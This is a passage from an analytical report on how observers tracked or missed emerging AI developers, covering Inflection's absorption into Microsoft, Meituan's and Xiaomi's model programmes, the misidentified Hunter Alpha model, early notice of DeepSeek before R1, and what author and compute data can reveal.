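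Inflection does not seem to have run out of money. Repaying all its investors at even the lower rate would have cost about $1.68 billion, roughly $1 billion more than Microsoft paid. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Inflection was to pay the rest from cash on hand. It may have needed less than that if some investors had contributed computing services instead of cash or accepted other terms. But a company with close to $1 billion left could have trained another large model.

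The next round of funding was probably a bigger worry. According to one account in the CMA's decision, Suleyman's team joined Microsoft partly because Microsoft had the money to continue their work. Microsoft argued that Pi had so few users that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for new models. Adept gave a similar explanation. Musk, meanwhile, raised four times Inflection's total in a single round. Access to future funding therefore explains the difference better than the amount each company had in 2023, but outsiders would have found it hard to judge at the time.

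Revenue matters mainly through its effect on investors. Pi was free, and Microsoft believed Inflection had not yet earned anything from it. But Anthropic raised money during its first two years without a product, and Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without one, so a lack of sales can't by itself explain why Inflection gave up.

Distribution is a more plausible explanation, since Musk could offer Grok to people who already used X, whereas Pi had to attract its own audience. Inflection reported one million daily users in March 2024 and said that growth was accelerating. But according to the CMA's figures, in February Pi ranked tenth of fourteen chatbots by website visits from Britain, far behind the ninth, and its share was not growing. The figures put Pi and Grok in the same band, between 0% and 5% of visits, but they exclude people who used Pi through its phone app or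 WhatsApp and those who used Grok inside X.

Character.AI's record is evidence against distribution as a general explanation for why developers fell behind. It had between 5% and 10% of British visits in January and February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude had less than 5%. Character.AI's founders still returned to Google that summer, while Anthropic stayed at the frontier.

The immediate cause was a decision by Inflection's leaders. They considered focusing on business customers, but Suleyman wanted something else, which the CMA has kept confidential, and the company then agreed to Microsoft's deal. Musk would have been much less likely to take a job at a larger company. Still, the choice is hard to separate from funding, because an offer from Microsoft is more attractive to a founder who expects trouble raising the next few billion dollars. The CMA's published decision omits most of Inflection's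 description of its difficulties, so outsiders can't tell how much the choice and the funding each mattered.

### A correct alert and a wrong forecast

In August 2023 the forum post *Inflection AI is a major AGI lab* argued that people should regard Inflection as a frontier developer on the scale of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, citing the company's chips, funding, current model and plans to train larger ones. The author added a note in April 2024 that Inflection no longer seemed on track to become a major laboratory after its break-up.

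The post correctly reported that Inflection had the means to train frontier-scale models and intended to do so. Inflection confirmed this three months later by announcing a model trained with about 10^25 operations. The post's forecast that Inflection would remain comparable to the leaders was wrong. Still, a government that had acted on that report, for example by asking Inflection how it tested its models for dangerous abilities, would not have been responding to a false alarm. Inflection had already signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments in July 2023.

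The report's conclusion that Inflection could train a very large model was sound, despite errors in some of the arithmetic behind it. The author estimated the speed of Inflection's cluster in three ways, and the results differed by a factor of more than fifty. Commenters pointed out that the highest estimate credited each H100 with about ten times its real speed. Correcting this reduces the difference to a factor of about five. Another commenter objected that Inflection's statement that its planned cluster had three times the compute used to train GPT-4 confused a machine's speed with the total work done in a training run. At 40% of their peak speed, 22,000 H100s could have done the estimated computation for GPT-4's training in about four weeks.

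One commenter doubted the forecast from the start, distrusting Suleyman's publicity and finding the memo on Inflection-1 too thin. The commenter expected Inflection to have less influence than OpenAI, DeepMind or Meta. This was the better prediction, but it relied mostly on an impression of Suleyman, and the commenter expected to be wrong. The commenter also accepted that Inflection had the computing power, so these doubts were not a reason to stop watching the company.

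Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Aleph Alpha all trained their own models, but none had become a leading developer by 2026. A warning in 2023 that these companies were trying to train their own models would therefore have been accurate, but a prediction that they would be leading developers in 2026 would have been wrong. These four cases were chosen because the companies fell behind, so they can't be used to estimate how often well-funded entrants fail.

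Even a correct alert about a developer can go out of date. After March 2024, Inflection still had its models and some of its chips, but the people who knew how to build the next model were at Microsoft. The CMA found that they could continue there with the products they had planned. Microsoft told the CMA that the teams making such moves would probably get larger as the number of AI researchers grew.

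## Meituan and Xiaomi as model developers

Outsiders could find out that Meituan and Xiaomi were working on language models well before either released a strong one, but it was much harder to tell how much they were spending and how large the models would be. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, and Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, are both listed in Hong Kong. Neither had to found a new company or raise money to start building models, so two of the signals that reveal start-ups were missing. When Meituan absorbed a start-up that also wanted to build large language models, it published the price to the dollar. Nine months later, when Microsoft took over Inflection's team, the press learned the price from an unnamed source.

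### The purchase of Light Year

Wang Huiwen, one of Meituan's founders, started Light Year in early 2023 to develop large language models. Wang Xing, Meituan's chief executive and Wang Huiwen's former university room-mate, announced in March that he would invest and join the board. On 29 June Meituan agreed to buy the whole company.

Meituan's *Connected Transactions* (2023), a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, gives the terms of its Light Year purchase. Meituan paid $233.7 million in cash, took on 367 million yuan of debt and gave Wang Huiwen 1 yuan. The total was about $285 million, almost exactly the net cash Light Year held. Two of the investors, both linked to Meituan directors, got back exactly what they had invested that May. The price therefore doesn't show how much Meituan thought the team was worth. In effect, Meituan refunded the investors and kept about 70 employees, who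 would continue working on language models, according to TMTPost's *Meituan Buys its Co-founder Wang Huiwen’s AI Venture Light Year* (2023).

Meituan published these details because the sellers included a recent director, the chief executive and a third director's investment fund. The exchange counts such sellers as "connected persons", and a company must announce a deal with them once it passes 0.1% of the company's size. If the sellers had been unconnected, Meituan would not have had to announce the deal under the ordinary rules on acquisitions, because it came to less than 5% of Meituan's size on every test the exchange applies.

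Li (2023) correctly interpreted the takeover as a sign that Meituan would do more in AI, but did not predict a frontier model. Meituan told shareholders to expect no material effect on its finances and connected the purchase to its mission of helping people "eat better, live better".

### LongCat in the earnings calls

On an earnings call on 21 March 2025, an analyst asked Meituan about its AI plans. Wang Xing replied that the company had built a language model called LongCat, with test results comparable to those of China's top models. He added that securing enough GPUs had been a top priority for the past year and that Meituan would spend more on them in 2025, according to Dolphin Research's *Meituan (Minutes)* (2025). Meituan released LongCat-Flash, the first widely available model in the series, less than six months later.

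cls.cn's *Wang Xing*, a news report on the same call, adds that LongCat's share of the company's use of language models had risen from 10% at the beginning of 2024 to 68%. Meituan therefore had a working model more than a year and a half before LongCat-Flash. Like Anthropic in 2022, it was using the model privately, and outsiders could not check how good it was.

The English version of the cls.cn report puts Meituan's spending on GPUs at "billions of dollars". It is a machine translation, and if Wang Xing meant yuan, the amount was only about a seventh as large. Dolphin Research's minutes don't include an amount, and they give Meituan's customer count as just over 70 million when it was 770 million. An analyst estimating the size of Meituan's cluster from these accounts could have been wrong by a factor of seven even with the right chip prices.

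Most people were more interested in other parts of the call than in LongCat. Dolphin Research's headline was about Meituan's overseas plans. KrASIA's *Meituan's next act* described the company as "all in" on AI and listed an in-house model among its three aims, so the signal was noticed by the definition used here. But the article gives LongCat only a couple of sentences. It also mentions that one of Meituan's food-ordering features carried a label crediting DeepSeek's R1, and quotes an employee saying that most of the AI projects had achieved little and that teams were doing them "to stay relevant". A reader could easily have concluded that Meituan was mainly a customer for other companies' models.

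### AI in a delivery company's accounts

Epoch AI could work out Z.ai's spending on computing from its listing documents because Z.ai does little except build models. Meituan's accounts also cover couriers, warehouses, hotel bookings and an overseas expansion. Meituan's *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2025* (2025), the last quarterly results that clearly predate LongCat-Flash's release, reported research and development spending of 5.77 billion yuan, 15% more than a year earlier. Meituan attributed the increase mainly to AI but gave no figure for AI spending.

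Even if AI accounted for the whole increase, that would be only about $108 million for the quarter. This figure would exclude whatever Meituan was already spending on AI and most of the cost of new chips, because companies record computers as assets and spread their cost over the years of use. A cluster that cost 1 billion yuan, written off evenly over five years, would add 50 million yuan to each quarter's expenses.

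The total for "unallocated items" in the same accounts made it look as if Meituan was cutting back, although its AI spending had risen. This item combines some company-wide costs, including part of Meituan's AI spending, with gains and losses on its investments. The loss fell by 62%, from 1.73 billion to 0.65 billion yuan, because the investments had risen in value. Meituan explained that higher AI spending had offset part of the improvement.

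Meituan's AI spending became harder to see as it grew. Yicai's *Meituan Founder Vows AI Offensive After China’s Delivery Price War* reported that the company lost 23.4 billion yuan in 2025 in a price war with Alibaba and JD.com. According to Meituan's *Announcement of the Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, research and development in the final quarter cost 1.6 billion yuan more than a year earlier, partly because of AI, while selling and marketing cost 14.4 billion more. In March 2026, about three years after the company began investing heavily in AI, Wang Xing told analysts about that investment and said Meituan might be one of the biggest spenders among Chinese companies that don't sell cloud computing, according to Dolphin Research's *Meituan (Trans)* (2026).

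Still, shareholders learned every quarter whether AI spending was rising, and analysts could ask the chief executive why. High-Flyer, an earlier parent company with another main business, was not listed and did not have to explain its spending to the public. Safe Superintelligence doesn't have to either. A listed parent's reports are most useful for establishing that an AI programme exists and is growing, but they give little indication of its size.

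### Xiaomi's cluster and its recruit from DeepSeek

The first strong sign from Xiaomi came in late December 2024, when Jiemian News' *Xiaomi accelerates AI push with 10,000-GPU cluster* reported, citing insiders, that the company had been working on the cluster for several months and that its chief executive, Lei Jun, was closely involved. Jiemian News described 10,000 GPUs as the basic requirement in China for developing a cutting-edge language model. Xiaomi's model team had started with about 6,500 GPUs.

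Within a day, on 27 December, investors had pushed Xiaomi's shares up by more than 6% and those of Kingsoft Cloud, a related company, up by more than 40%, according to LB Select's *Xiaomi's ecosystem surges, Xiaomi rises over 6%, Kingsoft Cloud skyrockets over 40%* (2024). High-Flyer drew no comparable reaction when it assembled the same number of chips.

Analysts had noticed the cluster but mostly expected Xiaomi to use it for small models. A broker's note quoted in AASTOCKS's *Xiaomi (01810.HK) is starting to build a large-scale computing cluster* emphasised models light enough to run on a phone, which Xiaomi had named as its main direction in 2023. Xiaomi had already fitted a model with 1.3 billion parameters onto its phones (TechNode, 2024). People close to the company told Moomoo that it was cautious about the cost of pre-training. Digitimes noted that Xiaomi's largest models had tens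 of billions of parameters, while those of its rival Vivo had reached hundreds of billions.

In April 2025 Xiaomi released MiMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. TechNave's *Meet Xiaomi's first AI large language model, MiMo* reported that it could beat OpenAI's o1-mini at mathematics and coding. The model's size gave little reason to expect a much larger successor, but its technical report, *MiMo* (2025), was more informative. The report covered the whole process, from pre-training data to the software for reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training that DeepSeek had used for R1. Xiaomi evidently had a team that could train a model from scratch, and it reportedly had the chips to try a bigger one. Eleven months after MiMo's release, Xiaomi was testing a model with a trillion parameters.

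The press also took an interest in one of Xiaomi's recruits, Luo Fuli, a key developer of DeepSeek's V2. TechNode reported that she had joined on 20 December 2024 to lead the work on large models. Digitimes said only that Xiaomi expected her to join, and in the spring TechNave reported that she had turned the company down. *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi* (Ngo, 2025) reported that Luo confirmed the move in a post on X in November 2025. Nobody had paid attention when DeepSeek hired its young researchers, but once V2 was well known, a single departure made the news. Even then, a careful reader couldn't be sure for almost eleven months that Luo had left for Xiaomi.

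### How large the models became

| Model | Release | Parameters | Evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo | April 2025 | 7 billion | Reported to beat o1-mini at mathematics and coding |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | September 2025 | 560 billion | Best open model on several reasoning tasks, in Meituan's tests |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | March 2026 | 1 trillion (test version) | Test version led OpenRouter's usage charts, according to Xiaomi's team |
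| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion, 48 billion active | Preview among the three most used models on OpenRouter |
| LongCat-2.5 | November 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, in Meituan's tests |

Most of these results come from the developers. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) says that Meituan's model did better than all others on VitaBench, Meituan's own test of practical business tasks. *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (Qin, 2026) gives the comparison with the two Claude models, which were no longer Anthropic's newest. The usage figures come from outside Meituan and Xiaomi, but they measure popularity, and a free model can be popular without being the best. The table is therefore good evidence that both companies had become serious developers, but not that either had released a first competitive model.

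Meituan's hardware would have confused anyone tracking Nvidia's sales. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on "tens of thousands of accelerators", but its conclusion doesn't name their maker. Wang reports in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* that Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese chips and 30 trillion tokens for LongCat-2.0, and had been adapting its software to Chinese chips since 2023. The model has 48 billion active parameters, so pre-training took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly two and a half times what DeepSeek's V3 needed and less than a tenth of California's threshold. Shen (2026) reports in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* that LongCat-2.0 matches DeepSeek's latest flagship in size and in the amount of text it can handle at once.

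### Mistaking Xiaomi's model for DeepSeek's

On 11 March 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared, with no developer named, on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers use many developers' models through one connection. Within days, many people speculated that DeepSeek was secretly testing its next model, V4. On 18 March, Xiaomi's MiMo team, by then led by Luo, revealed that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of MiMo-V2-Pro. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* page now carries the same information.

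A Reuters article from before the announcement, published by NDTV as *New AI Model Fuels Rumours About Chinese DeepSeek's Next-Gen Testing*, describes the evidence behind the wrong guess that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's V4. The model's advertised size and million-token context window matched what Chinese media expected of V4, which they thought might come out in April. In its answers to Reuters, Hunter Alpha gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same month that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the model's reasoning style was the strongest clue, because such a style is hard to disguise and reflects how a model was trained.

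These clues were reasonable, but each would also have been fairly likely if another Chinese company had built the model. Several developers were working at that scale. Two companies can stop collecting data in the same month, and a chatbot's account of its own training may be wrong. Reasoning style is a better clue, but people take their methods with them when they change jobs. Luo wrote after the announcement that she had seen how to move fast while "building DeepSeek R1", according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. Her experience may explain some of the resemblance, though nobody has established this. Developers also sometimes train on text written by other companies' models, which can make unrelated models sound alike.

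Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmarks, correctly concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek's V4, because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models and seemed to have a different architecture. Ruling out a developer is generally easier than identifying the right one. A clear mismatch with a company's known models is evidence against that company, although it may have changed its design, while a match may only mean that two companies made similar choices. To identify the developer, Ozkul would have needed to compare Hunter Alpha with models from other plausible developers.

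Observers trying to identify the mystery model's developer should have considered Xiaomi. Its cluster had been in the news for more than a year, its earlier MiMo model was free to download, and Luo had publicly confirmed that she led the team. But observers were waiting for a new DeepSeek model, so they compared the mystery model with what they expected from DeepSeek. Their alertness after R1 probably made this mistake more likely.

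Anonymous test releases were not unusual before Hunter Alpha. In February 2026 Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, admitted after five days that the model Pony Alpha was its own. Meituan put a preview of LongCat-2.0 on OpenRouter under the name Owl Alpha in late April, two months before the official release. By the end of June it was one of the three most used models on the service, and among users of the programming tool Claude Code only Claude Opus 4.8 was more popular, according to *美团发布LongCat-2.0大模型* (Wei, 2026).

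Outsiders can test an anonymous model for dangerous abilities, but they could never test Safe Superintelligence's work. However, a government that found something worrying in an anonymous model would not know whom to ask. Xiaomi took the opposite approach with its next models. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* reported on 18 September 2026 that the company was publicly broadcasting the training of two unreleased models under their own names. Xiaomi released both within four days.

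## Who noticed DeepSeek before January 2025

Chinese reporters had been writing about DeepSeek since 2023, and a few American specialists since at least May 2024. Only what they published before R1 came out on 20 January 2025 counts as proof that they noticed the company. Hardly anyone outside the AI industry was waiting for a DeepSeek release before then. In March 2026, by contrast, many people mistook Xiaomi's anonymous model for one of DeepSeek's because they were waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

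### The Chinese press

On 17 April 2023, days after High-Flyer announced that it would explore artificial general intelligence (AGI), the Chinese business news service Yicai Global reported the fund's plan in English (Xu, 2023, *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks*).

A month later, on 23 May, Yu published an interview with Liang Wenfeng that covered both the plan and the hardware. In her introduction, she took her count of companies with more than 10,000 GPUs from the business publication Caijing Eleven and called High-Flyer a hidden AI giant. People in the industry regarded 10,000 A100s as the minimum for training a large model from scratch, and by that standard, she wrote, High-Flyer had been in a position to train its own ChatGPT before the big technology companies. Her article clearly counts as notice, almost twenty months before R1. Caijing's count is weaker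 evidence because it apparently came from coverage of China's chip shortage.

Some of Yu's readers probably knew about High-Flyer but doubted it was serious about AI. She told Liang that people thought a quantitative fund might talk about AI to attract attention to its real business. He replied that the fund was no longer raising much money from the public.

When Yu interviewed Liang again, on 17 July 2024, DeepSeek was much better known. She counted it among China's seven large-model start-ups and called it the most discreet of them. China's largest technology companies had noticed it too, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had already cut their prices in response to its cheap V2 model. But Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones: twice as much because of their model designs and training methods, and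 twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. A reader who took this estimate seriously would have been unlikely to predict that DeepSeek would match OpenAI's best released model six months later.

Schneider and colleagues wrote just after R1's release that people in China's AI community had rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the price war, unless DeepSeek's competitors were watching it while most researchers talked about better-known companies. The claim also rests on recollection rather than a count of articles or posts.

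### Specialists writing in English

DeepSeek released V2 on 6 May 2024. The next day, SemiAnalysis published *OpenAI Is Doomed* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), which said the model was better than Meta's Llama 3 70B and cheaper to run. V2 had taken about a fifth as much computing to train as Llama 3 70B and a twentieth as much as GPT-4, and Patel and Nishball thought it performed nearly as well as GPT-4.

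They also checked whether DeepSeek was selling at a loss. DeepSeek had reported that a server with eight H800s could generate more than 50,000 tokens a second, or 180 million an hour. At DeepSeek's price, those tokens would bring in $50.40. Such a server cost about $15 an hour in China, which left a margin of up to 70%. No server is busy all the time, but Patel and Nishball concluded that DeepSeek had plenty of room to make money and that Chinese companies were now competitive. Their discussion of DeepSeek took up a few paragraphs of a long article mostly about OpenAI and Microsoft.

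A week after V2's release, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "a really good model" in issue 372 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2024). So at least one person at a leading American competitor had noticed DeepSeek. Clark thought the V2 paper showed that DeepSeek's team deeply understood the infrastructure needed to train ambitious models, and that China had many capable teams despite the export restrictions. But he compared V2 only with openly published models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Neither he nor Patel and Nishball predicted that DeepSeek would catch up with OpenAI.

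Clark had joked that DeepSeek must have hired some "inscrutable wizards" who could program Nvidia's chips at a low level, and had said that Chinese AI models would "be a thing", like Chinese electric cars. Yu quoted him in a Chinese interview in July. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the interview into English about half a year after Clark first published his remarks, and both remarks were stronger in the translation. "Inscrutable wizards" had become "unfathomable geniuses", and the comment about Chinese models had become a warning that they were a force to be reckoned with.

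In their introduction to the translation, Schneider and colleagues called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". They also wrote that its latest R1 model had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, referring to R1-Lite-Preview, an early version that DeepSeek had shown in November 2024. ArnoldIT's blog post *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) quoted the introduction on 31 December, so readers could have learned about three weeks before the release of R1 itself that DeepSeek had a reasoning model to rival OpenAI's.

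Few people seem to have been reading about DeepSeek before January 2025. ChinaTalk's archive shows 42 likes for a profile of the company from 9 December 2024 and 259 for an article about it from 26 January 2025. Likes are a crude measure and can arrive long after publication, but the difference is large. *The state of open-source LLMs as of summer 2024* (2024), a forum post prompted partly by a new DeepSeek model for programmers, acknowledged that its subject was "very niche" and that the forum's readers preferred policy.

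### Newspapers, investors and governments

The Financial Times covered High-Flyer and V2 in June 2024, seven months before R1. The summary in Ben's Bites' *How Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer Capital Management developed its DeepSeek-V2 open-source LLM* mentions the model's low cost and its place among China's best.

At least one American investor also seems to have noticed DeepSeek. Lux Capital, a venture capital firm, wrote that DeepSeek was now the world's leading model on a range of measures, and that no Chinese language model had held that position before. The text is undated, but its contents suggest it was written in November 2024, when the preview of R1 appeared. If so, this claim was bolder than anything the technical specialists had written.

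No official public warning about DeepSeek from before January 2025 is known, though a classified one may exist. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article from early 2025, cites reports that some Pentagon employees used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations nevertheless said they were surprised. The article infers that the intelligence agencies had done some initial research but had not issued a warning. That is plausible, but officials may also claim to be surprised after ignoring their analysts.

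American officials received one useful forecast, though it did not name DeepSeek. According to The Washington Times (2025), Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told a conference in June 2025 that her team had briefed senior officials, including members of the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, before the company released its first reasoning model. OpenAI told them it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up in about five months, but OpenAI had not expected it to be the company that did.

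| Published | Observer | Language | Time before R1 | What the observer noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2023 | Xu | English | 21 months | High-Flyer's plan to pursue AGI |
| 23 May 2023 | Yu | Chinese | 20 months | Its 10,000 A100s and its plan to train models from scratch |
| 7 May 2024 | Patel and Nishball | English | 8 months | V2's efficiency and low price |
| 13 May 2024 | Clark | English | 8 months | The team's engineering skill |
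| June 2024 | Financial Times, summarised by Ben's Bites | English | 7 months | A hedge fund's part in a leading Chinese model |
| 17 July 2024 | Yu | Chinese | 6 months | DeepSeek's research aims and the price war |
| By 31 December 2024 | Schneider and colleagues | English | at least 3 weeks | A reasoning model comparable to o1 |

### The fall in Nvidia's share price

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025) put the loss across the American market at more than $1 trillion.

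The fall in share prices is the best available measure of how much DeepSeek surprised investors, but it came oddly late. R1 had been public for a week, including four full trading days. V3 had been public for 32 days, and its report contained the cost figure that alarmed many people. Investors who followed AI papers could have sold in December. The fall therefore seems better explained by information spreading slowly, or by investors reacting to one another, than by anything new that happened that Monday.

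Nvidia's shares had already started to slip on Friday 24 January. Schneider and colleagues translated a discussion held two days later, in which Chinese investors and researchers noted that the shares had fallen that Friday even though Meta had raised its spending plans. DeepSeek's app may have done more than its papers to spread the news. Liu (2025), in *What Is the DeepSeek Effect*, dates the app's release to 15 January, and within two weeks it had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store.

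In an interview with Schneider and colleagues, Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub, gave a simpler reason for the delay. DeepSeek released V3 the day after Christmas and R1 on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, about the two worst days to seek attention in the West. The timing helps explain why the reaction took a week, or even a month, but not why so few people had heard of the company in 2024.

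Share prices also depend on what investors expect to happen to demand for chips. Someone who had followed DeepSeek since 2023 might still have sold Nvidia on 27 January because they feared that cheaper training would mean fewer orders, or that other investors would think so. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) recalls a fear that DeepSeek's low prices would turn AI models into a commodity. The Chinese group gave further reasons for pressure on the share price: demand from pre-training was growing more slowly, newer uses had not yet made up the difference, and Nvidia was moving customers from one generation of chips to the next. The fall shows that many investors changed their minds at the same time, but not how much of the change was about DeepSeek's abilities.

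### Language, large companies and export controls

Language does not seem to have been the main obstacle to noticing DeepSeek. Five of the seven texts in the table were in English, and DeepSeek published its technical reports in English too. The table is not a full count, and the Chinese press undoubtedly published more. Still, if Schneider and colleagues are right that DeepSeek seldom came up in China's own AI community, being able to read Chinese was not enough to make people aware of the company.

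The language barrier limited what English-language readers knew about DeepSeek as an organisation. ChinaTalk's translation of Yu's second interview, which explained how DeepSeek hired and why it wasn't seeking investors, appeared at least four months after the original. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese profiles from 2023 also described a 1,950-square-metre office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, and counts this among the signs that analysts missed. But the office looks important only in hindsight, since many companies that never built a strong model have offices that size.

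The habit of watching large technology companies explains more than language does, because it could have kept people in both China and the United States from noticing DeepSeek. One of Liang's business partners, whom Lazarus quotes from the Financial Times, remembered hearing him talk about a 10,000-chip cluster and thinking that only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could build one. Liu wrote in April 2025 that few people had imagined that innovation in large models would come from quantitative funds. Both accounts are recollections, but Yu had already described High-Flyer's move as unexpected in May 2023, long before there was a surprise to explain.

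DeepSeek's small size does not fully explain why it attracted so little notice, because China's six other large-model start-ups were small too. Unlike DeepSeek, they had products for the public and investors to please. Yu observed in July 2024 that DeepSeek's choice to do without these often left it in obscurity. The people who did notice it were, as might be expected, those who read its papers or competed with it on price.

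A Hoover Institution (2026) report argues that DeepSeek shocked American policymakers because they had assumed China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* likewise blames an assumption that America's lead was insurmountable. In From the New World's *How DC Missed DeepSeek*, Brian Chau recalls that nobody mentioned DeepSeek to him in Washington in 2024, and that people there remained fixated on export controls and infrastructure.

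All three accounts date from after R1, and Chau was arguing against Washington's priorities. The evidence from 2024 is mixed. OpenAI thought its lead was only a few months, so not everyone believed the lead was safe. Clark wrote in May that the restrictions had not stopped Chinese teams from doing serious work. Belief in a safe lead also cannot explain the lack of interest within China, where everyone knew which chips companies could still buy. It may well have kept American officials from looking, but showing that would require evidence of what they believed before R1.

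People who relied on the export controls had underestimated what DeepSeek could still do with H800 chips, on which it trained V3. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, explained that everyone had assumed leading models needed faster connections between chips than the H800 had, and that DeepSeek had designed its model and software around this weakness. Patel and colleagues instead pointed to the delay in tightening the controls, which they thought had let DeepSeek build a large cluster.

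### Whether specialists were surprised

The opposing view is that people who understood AI already knew about DeepSeek, and the failure was in passing that knowledge on. In the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough*, the intelligence scholar Amy Zegart said that DeepSeek had surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but none of Stanford's AI faculty. Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist, agreed. She was at a meeting with people from American AI companies when the news broke. She and other China specialists were surprised, but the people from the companies had been following DeepSeek for some time.

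The articles by Clark and by Patel and Nishball are the best support for this view because nobody could have adjusted them afterwards. They show that specialists understood V2's importance within a week. For the next eight months, anyone could read this analysis in English for free, but officials either did not hear of it or did not act on it. Chau thinks that common knowledge in the field usually takes about two years to reach Washington. That is only his impression, but DeepSeek fits it, since the news reached Washington about twenty-one months after High-Flyer's announcement, and only because of R1.

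In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. People who followed chip manufacturing expected it, because the manufacturer had made a comparable chip a year earlier, but Washington was astonished and tightened its export rules. Thompson had failed to anticipate that reaction, and on 27 January 2025 he admitted to making the same mistake with R1. Six days earlier he had written about R1's training method and low cost, but he had "totally failed to anticipate" what the news would mean for the wider argument about the United States and China.

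Thompson's correction only partly supports the opposing view, because he also wrote that the low cost of training V3 and running DeepSeek's models had been a big surprise to him. Mulligan said DeepSeek had stunned people in both industry and government. According to The Cipher Brief, many leading American developers were surprised too. Patel and colleagues were not surprised that a later model needed less computing power, because they considered falling costs normal in AI, but SemiAnalysis had been studying DeepSeek closely for months.

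These accounts conflict less when we consider what each person had noticed. By May 2024, specialists knew that DeepSeek was a skilled and unusually efficient developer. By the end of the year, readers of ChinaTalk knew it had a reasoning model that could compete with o1. None of the texts from before R1 contains a prediction that DeepSeek would publish such a model for anyone to download within weeks, or that investors would respond by selling Nvidia shares. The failure to pass knowledge on explains well why officials had not heard of the company, but it explains less well why they did not expect R1, since most specialists had not predicted it either.

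Officials also had trouble judging R1 once it was out. Fist, a technology policy researcher, told a US House committee that the first American reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own analysis of its model's abilities. He blamed a lack of technical expertise in government and asked for a team that could test foreign models quickly and predict the abilities of unreleased ones from papers, code and other clues. Quick testing would have helped in January 2025, but prediction is much harder, and the specialists who had read DeepSeek's papers most closely had only partly managed it.

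## What data on researchers and computing sites can reveal

The specialists who noticed DeepSeek in 2024 did so because they happened to read its papers closely. Collecting the same facts about every research team or every large computer depends less on one reader's curiosity, and may reveal an unfamiliar company before anyone is interested in it. Researchers have compiled such data on DeepSeek's authors and on AI data centres around the world.

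### DeepSeek's authors

Three months after R1's release, Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people behind five of the company's papers:

| Paper | Date | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 156 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 197 |
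| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 200 |

The five papers name 223 people, 31 of whom contributed to all five. Zegart and Johnston looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of researchers' publications, citations and institutions, and used a script to put each person's institutions in order. They found profiles for 211 people and institutions for 201, of whom 111 (55%) had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. Only 49 had ever been affiliated with an American institution, and 31 of these had spent just one year in the United States. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train leading AI researchers largely on its own. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors, and the share with purely Chinese careers hardly changed, at 54% (145 of 271).

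These career histories probably contain many errors. OpenAlex has to work out which papers belong to which person, and many Chinese researchers share a name. The American institutions in the study include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Texas and a fuel cell maker, where language-model engineers are unlikely to have worked. The histories also show Liang Wenfeng moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he had been running a hedge fund in Hangzhou for years. The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex merged the records of some DeepSeek staff with those of other people with the same names.

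If some records merge two people, the true share with purely Chinese careers is probably higher than 55%, because merging can only add foreign institutions to a career. Merging also inflates publication counts. Zegart and Johnston use these counts to argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press believed, but a median of 24 publications per author would be unusually high for a team with so many recent graduates. In addition, 49 of the 156 people listed on the V2 paper weren't researchers and worked only on data annotation, business or compliance.

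### Whether author data could have given warning

Author lists identify researchers only once a paper is published. The first of these papers came out in January 2024, after the model it described, so nobody could have used this method to anticipate DeepSeek's first model. But the method could have shown, a year before R1, that DeepSeek had a team of 86 people working on language models.

Over the next four months, the number of listed authors rose from 86 to 156, mostly because the V2 paper included annotators, designers and business staff. The first paper had listed 53 such people separately. With them included in both counts, the total rose by 12%, from 139 to 156. An analyst who kept counting only listed authors might have thought the team had nearly doubled.

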